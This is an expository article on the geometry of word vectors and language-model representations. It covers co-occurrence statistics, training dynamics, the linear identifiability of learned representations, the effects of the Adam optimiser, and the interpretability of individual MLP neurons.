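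When word vectors have too many dimensions, some of the dimensions encode noise because the attributes don't fill them all. Korchinski and colleagues estimate that analogies break down at around 2^(d/2)/σ dimensions, where d is the number of attributes and σ is the size of the noise. For eight attributes and σ = 1, this is about 16.

Real languages also lack words for most combinations of attributes. To imitate this, Korchinski and colleagues took the 4,096 combinations of 12 attributes and kept a random 15 per cent of the words, which left only about 2 per cent of the word pairs. They also added noise, but analogies still worked very well with 12 or more dimensions. The proof requires far more words than attributes. It also requires random deletion, which leaves the attributes nearly uncorrelated, but the gaps in a real vocabulary are unlikely to be random.

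In another test, they removed the direct evidence for a relation. For gender, this would mean setting the PMI of "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and every similar pair to zero. With eight attributes, such pairs make up only 256 of the 65,536 entries in the table. Accuracy on Wikipedia barely fell. The direction for gender evidently depends much more on how "man" and "woman" relate to the rest of the vocabulary than on how they relate to each other.

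### Equal strengths and interacting attributes

In the example, gender had a stronger signal than age, so its direction was unique. If the signals are equally strong, their eigenvalues are equal, and any rotated pair of directions fits the table equally well. Two-dimensional vectors lose nothing, because the four words form the same square at any rotation. One-dimensional vectors keep only one direction, and that direction is arbitrary. It could lie halfway between gender and age, which would put "boy" at one end, "woman" at the other, and "man" and "girl" at the same point in between.

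In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) find such ties among categories that form a tree. They assume that words closer together in WordNet, a database of word meanings, occur together more often, which holds on average in Wikipedia-style co-occurrence statistics. For a small tree of organisms, the theory predicts a component that separates animals from plants, followed by two components with equal eigenvalues. These two can be a contrast between birds and fish and a contrast between flowers and trees, or they can be two mixtures of those contrasts, such as one that separates birds and flowers from fish and trees. Noise breaks the tie and can select a mixture. Nava and Wyart find the predicted order, from broad divisions to fine ones, in word2vec-style vectors and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google.

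Attributes can also interact. Suppose female words tend to occur near adult words of either gender, and male words near young ones. The PMI then gains a cross-term, c, which multiplies the gender of one word by the age of the other, in both orders. Without constants, the coefficients form the table

| | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | γ_gender | c |
| Age | c | γ_age |

The eigenvectors of this table are the learned principal directions. They are turned away from gender and age by an angle θ, where

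tan 2θ = 2c / (γ_gender − γ_age).

With coefficients of 0.3 and 0.2 and a cross-term of 0.1, tan 2θ is 2 and θ is 31.7 degrees. This calculation omits the normalising terms that make the co-occurrence probabilities sum correctly, so the angle in a complete model would differ somewhat. Because the denominator is the difference between the two coefficients, a small cross-term can turn the directions a lot when the coefficients are similar. If they are equal, even a tiny cross-term turns the directions by 45 degrees.

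In the example, the first component is 0.85 times gender plus 0.53 times age. A one-dimensional model would place "boy" at −0.83, "man" at −0.20, "girl" at 0.20 and "woman" at 0.83. Someone looking at this order could easily call it a gender scale, even though age makes "woman" score four times as high as "girl".

Two dimensions are enough to keep both attributes linear, but the attributes' directions are no longer perpendicular. The step from "man" to "woman" and the step from "girl" to "woman" are now about 66 degrees apart instead of 90, and no rotation can undo this change.

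An uneven vocabulary has a milder effect than a cross-term. If the strengths are the original ones, with no cross-term, but there are three words like "woman" and three like "boy" for every word like "man" or "girl", the first principal component turns about 22 degrees from gender towards age, because the words are more spread out in that direction. The gender and age steps stay at right angles. Principal component analysis gives a mixed direction whether the cause is a cross-term or an uneven vocabulary, so we can only tell whether the attributes themselves have become entangled by comparing the steps.

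### Which directions training learns first

The calculations so far find the best vectors for a given table. Word2vec starts from random vectors and changes them gradually, so it might stop somewhere else. Karkada and colleagues solved the course of training for a close approximation to it. They replaced the training loss with a simpler one that matches it while the vectors are small, used one table of vectors in place of two, and weighted word pairs evenly. Training then amounts to fitting the dot products of the vectors to

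M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / {½ [P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]}.

M* is close to PMI when a pair's ratio is near 1, but it always lies between −2 and 2, so it stays finite even for pairs that never occur together. For "man", its values are 0.571 with "man", 0.182 with "boy", −0.500 with "woman" and −0.857 with "girl". The eigenvalues are 2.11 for gender and 0.75 for age. The unwanted product of gender and age reappears, but its eigenvalue is only 0.03.

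From very small random vectors, training learns these directions one at a time. The spread of the words along each direction stays near its starting value v₀ for a while, then rises quickly and levels off at the eigenvalue λ. The rise happens at about

t = (1/λ) log(λ/v₀).

If v₀ is 0.0001, gender appears at about 4.7 units of time and age at about 11.9. Between those times, the model has two dimensions but effectively uses one, so "man" and "boy" have nearly the same vector. Stopping training early therefore has the same effect as giving the vectors too few dimensions. In this account, a direction stays once training has learned it, but semantic structure in small transformers can fade later in training.

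Karkada and colleagues compared this simplified method with word2vec on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using 200-dimensional vectors. The simplified method scored 65.1 per cent on the analogies, close to word2vec's 68.0 per cent, and learned similar components in a similar order. The largest components corresponded to topics. Words near the first included names typical of biographies, such as "jones", "scott" and "gary". The second component concerned government and the third geography, but the hundredth had no obvious theme.

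None of these early components was an attribute like gender. Karkada and colleagues found that each kind of difference between paired words, such as "man" minus "woman" and "king" minus "queen", was concentrated in a handful of the larger components but didn't match any single one. For the difference between verb forms such as "went" and "going", many of the important components related to history or change over time. As training added components, the shared part of the differences first became clearer, then harder to distinguish from noise. So the attributes people name are often combinations of the directions that training learns, even in a model with no hidden layers.

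The theory has gaps. The argument for random starting vectors is not a complete proof. Karkada and colleagues also have a formula for the final vectors under some uneven weightings, in which each pair's weight is the product of one number for each of its two words, but they don't know which vectors the model learns under other weightings. A single table also can't represent the pattern in which words with opposite values of an attribute tend to appear together, as nouns and verbs might in short sentences, because the coefficient γ is then negative and has no real square root. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, point out that two tables can, by reversing the sign of that direction in one of them. Negative coefficients aren't rare, since about half of the eigenvalues on Wikipedia were negative.

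### From word pairs to next-token prediction

A language model predicts words from whole contexts rather than single neighbours. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, therefore use a table with one row for each possible next token and one column for each distinct context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. Because the table isn't square, they use singular value decomposition instead of eigenvectors. It finds pairs of directions, one across tokens and one across contexts, and gives each pair a strength called its singular value.

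The grammar in which "the girl lost" precedes "her" and "the boy lost" precedes "his" gives a very small case. If we keep only the two pronouns as possible next tokens and the four person words as subjects, the centred table is:

| Next token | the man lost | the woman lost | the boy lost | the girl lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | −½ | +½ | −½ | +½ |
| his | +½ | −½ | +½ | −½ |

The only nonzero singular value is 1.41. Its direction separates "her" from "his" among the tokens, and female from male subjects among the contexts. Age has no direction because it doesn't affect the next token.

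In the theory, the token directions determine the model's unembeddings, and the context directions determine its final contextual representations. Gender therefore appears in the unembeddings of the pronouns and in the representations of the contexts that precede them. The theory doesn't cover the input embedding of "girl".

Zhao and Thrampoulidis use ones and zeros instead of probabilities because, when training continues for a very long time, the gaps between the scores of possible and impossible tokens become much larger than the gaps among possible tokens. The model has to keep widening the first kind of gap to give impossible tokens a probability close to zero, while differences in probability among possible tokens need only finite gaps. With ones and zeros, a context followed by "her" 99 per cent of the time and "his" 1 per cent of the time has the same column as one where the two are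 equally common. An attribute that only shifts frequencies would therefore not appear in the dominant geometry, although the smaller, finite part of the scores could still contain it.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis adapt earlier results to show that, with a squared-error version of the training loss, the time needed to learn each direction is inversely proportional to its singular value. In the pronoun example, quadrupling the number of distinct contexts that reveal gender would double the singular value and halve the learning time. In their experiments with the usual loss, cross-entropy, training followed roughly the same order. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is" followed by a plant's name. By epoch 20 it distinguished animals from plants, and it learned finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

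Individual directions were hard to interpret on more natural text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built tables with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and from WikiText-2, a sample of Wikipedia. Recognisable groups appeared when they combined the signs of five to seven directions. In TinyStories, for example, positive values on the first two directions picked out verbs, and the sign of the third separated past from present tense. A category that people use can therefore correspond to a region defined by several directions rather than to a single direction. This evidence is weaker than a probe's accuracy on new words, because the researchers judged the groups by reading lists of their most typical members, and only some sign patterns gave coherent groups.

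The theory also assumes that vectors are at least as long as the vocabulary and that context vectors can take any value. Real models have far shorter vectors, and their layers restrict which context vectors are possible. Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect short vectors to keep the directions with the largest singular values, and a small test with squared error supported this. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) studies short vectors with cross-entropy, but for a model that predicts from only one previous token. A theorem in the paper shows that, when the model uses a single table, its prediction gain on the tokens it has trained on is below 1 by an amount of order V/d², where V is the vocabulary size and d is the length of the vectors. With 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, V/d² is about 0.003. Such a model can therefore predict accurately with vectors much shorter than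 the vocabulary, but the theorem doesn't show which attributes the vectors contain.

Yao and colleagues study the early stages of training in more realistic networks, including the input embeddings that Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave out. In these embeddings, effects visible from a single token appear before effects that depend on combinations of tokens. In their addition task, the embeddings first arranged the numbers in order along a line and later also separated odd numbers from even ones.

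*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives approximate formulas for the early weights of transformers that consist only of attention layers, which combine information from different positions. After s steps with learning rate η, the output weights are approximately sη times a table of which token directly follows which. The weights that carry information forward from earlier tokens are at first proportional to η², so they grow more slowly. The table's entries are larger for frequent tokens, whereas PMI corrects for frequency. A rare word's attributes should therefore have less influence at this stage. These transformers have no separate embedding table, so the formulas describe how they process tokens, not stored token vectors.

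### Attributes with more than two values

Most attributes need more than the two values +1 and −1. Even gender needs a third, for words like "stone". Korchinski and colleagues add a neutral value to their model and assume that neutral words occur equally often near male and female ones. "Stone" then falls at zero on the male–female direction, halfway between "man" and "woman". A second direction separates words that have a gender from words that don't, so gender takes up two dimensions instead of the single column it has in a hand-built table.

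Age has a natural order, and a person would probably give it one column with evenly spaced values. Suppose the vocabulary has three age words, "child", "adult" and "pensioner". Let each have an association of 1 with itself, ½ with its neighbour in age, and ¼ with the word two places away. Vectors whose dot products match these numbers, after subtraction of their average, are:

| Word | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
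|---|---|---|
| child | −0.61 | 0.26 |
| adult | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| pensioner | 0.61 | 0.26 |

The first coordinate increases evenly with age, so age is linear, but the three words don't lie on a line. "Adult" is at a distance of 1 from both "child" and "pensioner", which would be 2 apart on a line but are only 1.22 apart. The step from "child" to "adult" makes an angle of about 104 degrees with the step from "adult" to "pensioner". An age direction estimated from one of these pairs would therefore point the wrong way for the other, although a probe fitted to all three words would recover age exactly.

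In their 2026 paper, Karkada and colleagues derive this kind of curve for time and place. They start by observing that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, and hardly at all on which months they are. January occurs with February about as often as June does with July. In a table of these co-occurrences, each row is therefore the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any table with this pattern are waves.

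The slowest waves, with one cycle per year, usually have the largest eigenvalues. They come as a sine and a cosine of equal strength, and plotting one against the other puts the months around a circle. Waves with two cycles per year come next and bend the circle into a saddle. If the association between months declines exponentially with distance, the size of the nth wave is

aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)],

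where σ measures how slowly the association declines, on a scale where the year has a length of 2. For σ = 1, the first three sizes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The later waves are small but not negligible, and a column with values from 1 to 12 contains none of this. It also puts December and January as far apart as possible.

Years don't wrap around, so their vectors form an open curve, and higher-frequency waves add ripples to it. A linear probe can still read the year by combining waves of different lengths, just as a sum of sines and cosines can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove, for the simpler periodic case, that the squared error of the best probe is roughly inversely proportional to the number of components, and they found the same scaling for years in vectors built from Wikipedia. A linear probe for the year can therefore succeed even if the vectors lie along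 a strongly curved path.

The predicted shapes for months, years and US states also appeared inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. When the prompt contained only the name of the month, "May" was out of place on the circle, presumably because it is also a common verb. After "The month of the year is", it moved towards its proper position through the layers. Gemma represented the states' geography clearly, but the largest component reflected whether a name consisted of one token or two, as in "New York". The researchers left that component out of their map.

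Karkada and colleagues removed every month-to-month association from the Wikipedia table and still obtained the circle of months with 1,000-dimensional vectors, so the circle doesn't depend on the months occurring near each other. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. As with gender, the arrangement comes from many words that share the attribute.

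Word vectors can encode continuous and binary attributes together. Karkada and colleagues show that when season and several binary attributes affect co-occurrence independently, the PMI splits into perpendicular parts, with a set of waves for season and one direction for each binary attribute. The additive formula for a word's vector still holds, but season contributes a point on a curve, while gender contributes a step along a line.

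Other regularities in word statistics produce other shapes. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument from shifts along a line or circle to more general symmetries. The extended argument explains why large language models arrange stars and other celestial objects spherically, using the symmetry of the sky under rotation.

These curves also affect what models do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports curved representations of attributes such as temperature and colour. When the researchers gradually moved a model's internal vector along such a curve, the model's descriptions of temperature and names for colours changed smoothly and predictably.

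## Why the same predictions fit many coordinate systems

Word statistics do not fully determine a set of word vectors. For example, when two attributes have equally strong signals, any rotated pair of directions fits the co-occurrence table equally well. The vectors in a next-token model are even less constrained, because the model's scores are dot products between context vectors and unembeddings, and a change to one set can cancel a change to the other. The directions for gender and age can therefore be at almost any angle to each other, even if their signals differ in strength.

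### A shear that changes no prediction

The four person words can serve as the possible next tokens, with their gender and age values from the hand-built table as unembeddings. If the context is "her mother is a tall", the model's final vector might be (2, 1), which raises the scores of female words strongly and those of adult words slightly. The scores are 3 for "woman", 1 for "girl", −1 for "man" and −3 for "boy". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002.

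Now multiply every unembedding by the matrix M = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]]. This adds half of each word's second number to its first, a change known as a shear. To compensate, multiply every context vector by the inverse transpose of M, which subtracts half of the first number from the second. The context vector (2, 1) becomes (2, 0), and the scores stay the same:

| Next token | Original unembedding | After the shear | Score in both cases |
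|---|---|---|---|
| woman | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 3 |
| girl | (1, −1) | (0.5, −1) | 1 |
| man | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | −1 |
| boy | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1) | −3 |

The same cancellation works for every context and every invertible matrix. If f is a context vector and g an unembedding, then

(M⁻ᵀf) · (Mg) = fᵀM⁻¹Mg = f · g.

The step from "man" to "woman" is still (2, 0), but the step from "boy" to "man" has changed from (0, 2) to (1, 2), so the angle between the two steps has fallen from 90 degrees to 63.4. Gender is still a linear function of the coordinates, equal to the first number minus half the second, but the first number now depends on age as well as gender.

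Other matrices can rescale a coordinate without changing the scores, for example by dividing the first number of every unembedding by ten and multiplying the first number of every context vector by ten. Principal component analysis of the unembeddings would then rank age ahead of gender, although gender affects the predictions as much as before.

Adding the same vector to every unembedding also leaves the predictions unchanged, because it changes all the scores in a given context by the same amount and softmax depends only on the differences between them. Adding (3, 3) to the original unembeddings moves "man" to (2, 4) and "girl" to (4, 2). The cosine between the two words rises from −1 to 0.8, so a shift that has no effect on predictions can change whether two words look similar or opposite.

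### What models with equal predictions share

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that for a large family of models these are the only possible differences, provided the vectors are varied enough. The argument is short. Write f(x) for one model's context vector and g(y) for its unembedding of token y, and use f′ and g′ for a second model with vectors of the same length, d. If the models assign the same probabilities, they agree on the log of the ratio between any token y and a reference token y₀:

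f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(x) · [g′(y) − g′(y₀)].

Choose d tokens whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of the others produces any one of them. Put the first model's differences in the rows of a matrix L and the second model's in the rows of L′. Then L f(x) = L′ f′(x), and so

f(x) = L⁻¹L′ f′(x).

The matrix L⁻¹L′ does not depend on x, so a single linear map converts every context vector of one model into the corresponding vector of the other. The diversity condition requires that both the context vectors and the unembedding differences span all d dimensions. In experiments with finite data, Roeder, Metz and Kingma found that separately trained models came closer to this linear relationship as model capacity and the amount of data increased.

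The four person words satisfy the unembedding half of the condition in two dimensions, because the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "man" to "boy" point in different directions. The shoe grammar does not. The word after "lost" is always "her" or "his", so if we consider just this prediction, there is one unembedding difference. Suppose the unembeddings are (1, 0) for "her" and (−1, 0) for "his". Two models could then have these context vectors:

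| Context | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the man lost | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| the woman lost | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| the boy lost | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| the girl lost | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Both models make identical predictions because the second number in each vector never affects a score. In model A, the second number is age. In model B, age is the product of the two numbers, and no weighted sum of them recovers it. No linear map takes one set of vectors to the other.

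This problem is especially likely with small synthetic vocabularies. The vectors for V tokens have at most V − 1 independent differences. With the 29 words in Elman's corpus, a softmax model with 150-dimensional vectors would have at least 122 dimensions that cannot affect its predictions. A large language model usually has many more tokens than dimensions, so it can satisfy the condition much more easily.

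*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that fail the diversity condition or have vectors of different lengths. It defines a model's effective complexity as the number of dimensions in the part of each vector that contributes to the dot products. In the pronoun example, this number is 1 for both models. Two models make the same predictions exactly when invertible linear maps connect the contributing parts of their vectors, with the map for unembeddings compensating for the map for context vectors. The rest of each vector can differ in any way, as the second number does in models A and B.

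This determines which kinds of linearity equivalent models share. Within the effective part, the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "boy" to "girl" are parallel if and only if there is a fixed, nonzero number β such that, for every context x,

log [P(woman | x) / P(man | x)] = β log [P(girl | x) / P(boy | x)].

In the example with the tall mother, both logarithms are 4. Since the equation contains only probabilities, a researcher could test it without looking at any vectors, and all models with the same predictions must give the same result. The equation does not specify the angle between gender and age.

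Marconato and colleagues prove a similar result for probes. Suppose we append a question such as "Is this person female?" to a context, and the vector after the question is a fixed linear function of the vector before it, plus a constant. A linear probe on the earlier vector can then compute the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". If this holds within the effective part of one model, it holds in every model with the same predictions. The probe predicts the model's own answer, which may differ from the label a person would give.

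In real models, parallel steps often appear in plots of the whole vectors, which this guarantee does not cover. Marconato and colleagues point out that large distortions outside the effective part would hide these steps. They suggest that either the diversity condition holds in these models or some feature of training keeps the distortions small.

The theorem also requires two models to make exactly the same predictions, which real models never do. Softmax can't assign a probability of zero, so no finite vectors can reproduce the shoe grammar, where "his" never follows "the girl lost". Finite vectors could reproduce a grammar that used the expected pronoun 98 per cent of the time, with a score gap of log 49, or about 3.9, between the two pronouns. With limited capacity or data, two models may also represent rare contexts quite differently, because errors there add little to the average loss.

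### What this means for the input table

These theorems concern the final context vectors and the unembeddings. The embedding of "girl" in the input table passes through all the layers before it affects a prediction, so equal predictions do not imply that a linear map connects two models' input tables.

We can change the input table's coordinates at least as freely as those of the unembeddings. In a transformer, each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result to it. The stream starts as the embedding. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that every read and write uses a matrix. If we multiply the whole stream by an invertible matrix, we can therefore cancel the change by adjusting the other matrices, apart from complications due to normalisation. This means we can apply the same shear to the embeddings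 as to the unembeddings above.

Nonlinear layers also allow models with different embeddings to make the same predictions. One model's embeddings might encode gender as a weighted sum of two numbers, while another's encode it as a product that an early layer computes. From there on, the two models could be the same. In general, the predictions guarantee only that words with different effects on later text have different rows in the embedding table, which makes attributes decodable only in the trivial sense, by memorisation.

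If a model uses the same table for embeddings and unembeddings, the theorem covers both. A shear of the residual stream then requires further changes to the layers, because it would multiply embeddings by one matrix and unembeddings by its inverse transpose. The two matrices are equal only for rotations and reflections.

### Theorems that recover hidden attributes

Linear equivalence relates one model to another, while other theorems relate a model's vectors to the hidden attributes that generated its data, under assumptions about how those attributes produced the data.

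*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger et al., 2024) considers a generator that assigns each example a hidden point on a sphere, scattered around the centre of the example's class. The model sees only the example and learns to predict its class, using the same loss as next-token prediction. At the lowest possible loss, the learned vector is a linear function of the hidden point. If the learned vectors also have length 1, the function is a rotation or a reflection.

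Much of this result follows from how the points are distributed. The theorem assumes that the log-odds between two classes are a weighted sum of the hidden coordinates, as they are in the model. Text fits this assumption when gender and age contribute separately to the log-odds of the next word. The grammar that chooses "agreed" for two people of the same age and "argued" otherwise does not fit, because its log-odds depend on the product of the two ages. The theorem also assumes that hidden points can lie anywhere on the sphere. A season can take any position around a circle, but the four person words occupy only four points. Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem allows any rotation of the coordinates, so it gives no reason to expect an attribute to line up with an axis.

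Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, use discrete attributes, which suit words better. They find that the context vector is approximately

f(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithm of the probability, given the context, of every combination of attribute values. For gender and age, the list has four entries: female adult, female child, male adult and male child.

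We can check this by hand when the next token is one of the four person words. Only "woman" is female and adult, so the probability of "woman" equals the probability of that combination. Therefore

f(x) · [g(woman) − g(man)] = log P(female adult | x) − log P(male adult | x),

and the other pairs of nouns give similar equations. The attribute values themselves don't appear. If one context makes a female person 60 per cent likely and another makes her 99 per cent likely, the log-odds are 0.41 and 4.60, even if the person is female in both cases. A position along the model's gender direction therefore reflects the strength of the evidence as well as which gender it favours.

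If gender and age are independent given the context, the log-probabilities of "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" depend on just two log-odds, one for each attribute. But some contexts link the two attributes. After "the father and his daughter arrived, and I greeted the", a model might give "man" and "girl" probabilities of 0.49 each and "woman" and "boy" 0.01 each. Male and female are equally likely, as are adult and child, so the two log-odds don't show that "woman" and "boy" are nearly ruled out. To represent that, a model needs a third dimension, for gender multiplied by age. The theorem treats all combinations alike, so it doesn't exclude this product.

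The general theorem needs more conditions when a token only partly reveals the attributes. The context and next token together must determine the combination of attributes up to a small error ε. Liu and colleagues choose a set of anchor tokens whose unembedding differences span the space. The probabilities of the combinations given one anchor must differ from those given another by a distance that is small compared with 1/|log ε|. Once the context is also known, switching between anchors must change the log-probability of any combination only slightly.

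"Her" and "his" are too far apart to meet the closeness requirement. In a grammar that uses the expected pronoun 98 per cent of the time, the distance between them is 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas 1/|log ε| would be about 0.07 if ε were one in a million. The clearest gender cues therefore can't serve as anchors, which must span the whole space while revealing little about the attributes. Liu and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for natural language because each concept can correspond to many tokens, and they report supporting results from simulations and from Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. The condition is much less plausible in a small grammar where one word reveals an attribute almost completely.

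The matrix A can also discard attributes. In the shoe grammar, "her" is equally likely to refer to a woman or a girl, so the columns of A for female adults and female children are identical. The difference between them therefore does not affect the vector. Even when A preserves an attribute, it can stretch or shear it.

### How training narrows the choice

Every sheared copy of a model has the same loss, but training reaches some copies more easily than others. Suppose training can freely change both the context vectors, stored as the rows of a matrix F, and the unembeddings, stored as the rows of a matrix G. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves the difference FᵀF − GᵀG, a result that Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, takes from earlier work. If both matrices start near zero, this difference also starts near zero and stays there.

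Suppose four contexts have vectors at the same four corners as the person words. FᵀF and GᵀG are then both four times the identity matrix, so their difference is zero. After the shear, FᵀF is [[4, −2], [−2, 5]] and GᵀG is [[5, 2], [2, 4]]. Their difference is no longer zero, so gradient descent from small values cannot end at this sheared solution. A rotation changes both products in the same way, so their difference stays zero.

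Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, has a similar effect. The squared entries in the two tables sum to 16 before the shear and 18 after it, while any rotation leaves the sum at 16. Weight decay also shrinks parts of the vectors that do not improve predictions, such as the second number in models A and B. In a transformer, the penalty applies to the weights that compute the context vectors rather than to the vectors themselves, so these calculations are only a guide.

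Normalisation is also more compatible with rotations than with shears. A common form divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared coordinates. Rotation leaves this divisor unchanged, but a shear changes it by different factors for different vectors.

If these effects leave only a choice of rotation, and the starting values have no preferred direction, gradient descent should settle on a random rotation in each run. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting values. McCann used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's vectors from a small number of features. An autoencoder trained on one copy worked badly on the others, and from the second layer onwards its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average vector. After McCann fitted a single rotation to align each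 pair of copies, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and the expected distance for random rotations is 32.

This suggests that the copies differ mainly by a rotation. But the reconstruction score is a weak test of whether they share features, because random vectors with the right mean and covariance scored 94 to 98 per cent in a control. The comparison covers only small models, and McCann didn't test whether a more general linear map would fit better.

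### Optimisers that depend on the axes

Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's correction by a running estimate of that correction's typical size. The direction of its step therefore depends on the choice of axes. Suppose gradient descent would move a vector along (0.8, 0.6). Adam's first step would be along (1, 1), because it divides each correction by its own magnitude. If we first rotated the coordinates so that the correction became (1, 0), Adam would move along the first axis. Rotated back, that step would point along (0.8, 0.6), about 8 degrees away from (1, 1).

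Singh proves that if an optimiser applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate of the current gradient, as Adam does on its first step, some rotations of the coordinates change the step it takes. Singh tested this on a transformer's attention layers, where the matrices that compute queries and keys affect attention scores only through their product. Singh could therefore rotate the two matrices together without changing what the initial model computed. The original and rotated copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training their products differed by 56 per cent in relative size.

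The choice of optimiser can also affect which directions the model learns. In another experiment, Singh used too few measurements to determine a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3, meaning it has only three independent directions. Nine optimisers fitted the measurements. At each optimiser's best learning rate, the four whose updates rotate with the coordinates came closer to the original matrix than the five that act on individual coordinates. Adam's relative error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at all five learning rates at which it fitted the data. Replacing its separate step size for each coordinate with a shared one reduced the error from 0.570 to 0.201.

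Whether an optimiser respects rotation doesn't fully explain these results. One coordinate-wise optimiser recovered the matrix almost perfectly when Singh reduced its step size over a longer period, and one rotation-respecting optimiser often did worse than Adam on matrices of other sizes. Still, these results are a reason for caution about applying the word2vec theory that gradient descent learns strong directions before weak ones to models trained with Adam.

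In real transformers, the coordinate axes do differ from random directions. Elhage and colleagues examined a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of them sometimes took extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which rises when a few values are much larger than the rest. Kurtosis should be close to 3 if features point in random directions, but it was far higher in the model. It fell to almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the vectors.

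Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the extreme values. Layer normalisation depends slightly on the axes, but removing this dependence left the extreme values in place. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, so successful training doesn't require a special set of axes. By elimination, they suspected the Adam optimiser, but did not consider this proved. Researchers later removed the extreme values by running Adam in a rotated coordinate system, which supports this explanation.

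Extreme values in some coordinates do not show that those coordinates stand for attributes such as gender. If the Adam optimizer placed the same features on axes in every run, reordering the coordinates and flipping some signs would make separately trained models match. McCann found that reordering the Pythia models' coordinates brought the models no closer than expected by chance.

Adam can also shift a whole table of vectors. In a softmax model, the corrections to all the unembeddings in a given context add up to zero, so gradient descent leaves their average unchanged. Adam rescales each token's correction separately, so the sum is no longer zero and the average can drift. Shifting every unembedding by the same amount has no effect on predictions. Stollenwerk (2025) argues in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that this rescaling is one cause of anisotropy, in which word vectors cluster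 in one region of the space instead of spreading evenly around the origin. A modified version of Adam reduced the clustering and improved the embeddings. The cosine between "man" and "girl" can therefore depend partly on the optimiser.

### Why single neurons can be easier to interpret

The freedom to rotate disappears where a network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating back doesn't cancel the effect of the first rotation.

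Transformers apply such nonlinear functions inside their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a single hidden unit of an MLP, measured after the nonlinear function. Reordering the neurons along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged, but mixing the neurons generally changes it. A neuron is therefore a more natural unit to interpret than a coordinate of an embedding.

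Several studies in late 2026 reported that most neurons are easier to understand than researchers had thought. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counted positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of them have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

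Tigges and colleagues supported part of this claim with experiments on another Qwen model. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Even if individual neurons are understandable, a full account of one prediction may therefore get longer as models grow.

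A neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still have a consistent effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

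These findings do not imply that embedding coordinates are interpretable. Each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Suppose a neuron is active for female words and its fixed vector is (0.8, 0.6). This is the gender direction in the rotated table of person words, so the neuron moves the stream along gender without affecting age. It still changes both stored numbers, and neither is a gender coordinate. A researcher would have to choose new axes after training to get a single gender coordinate for the stream.

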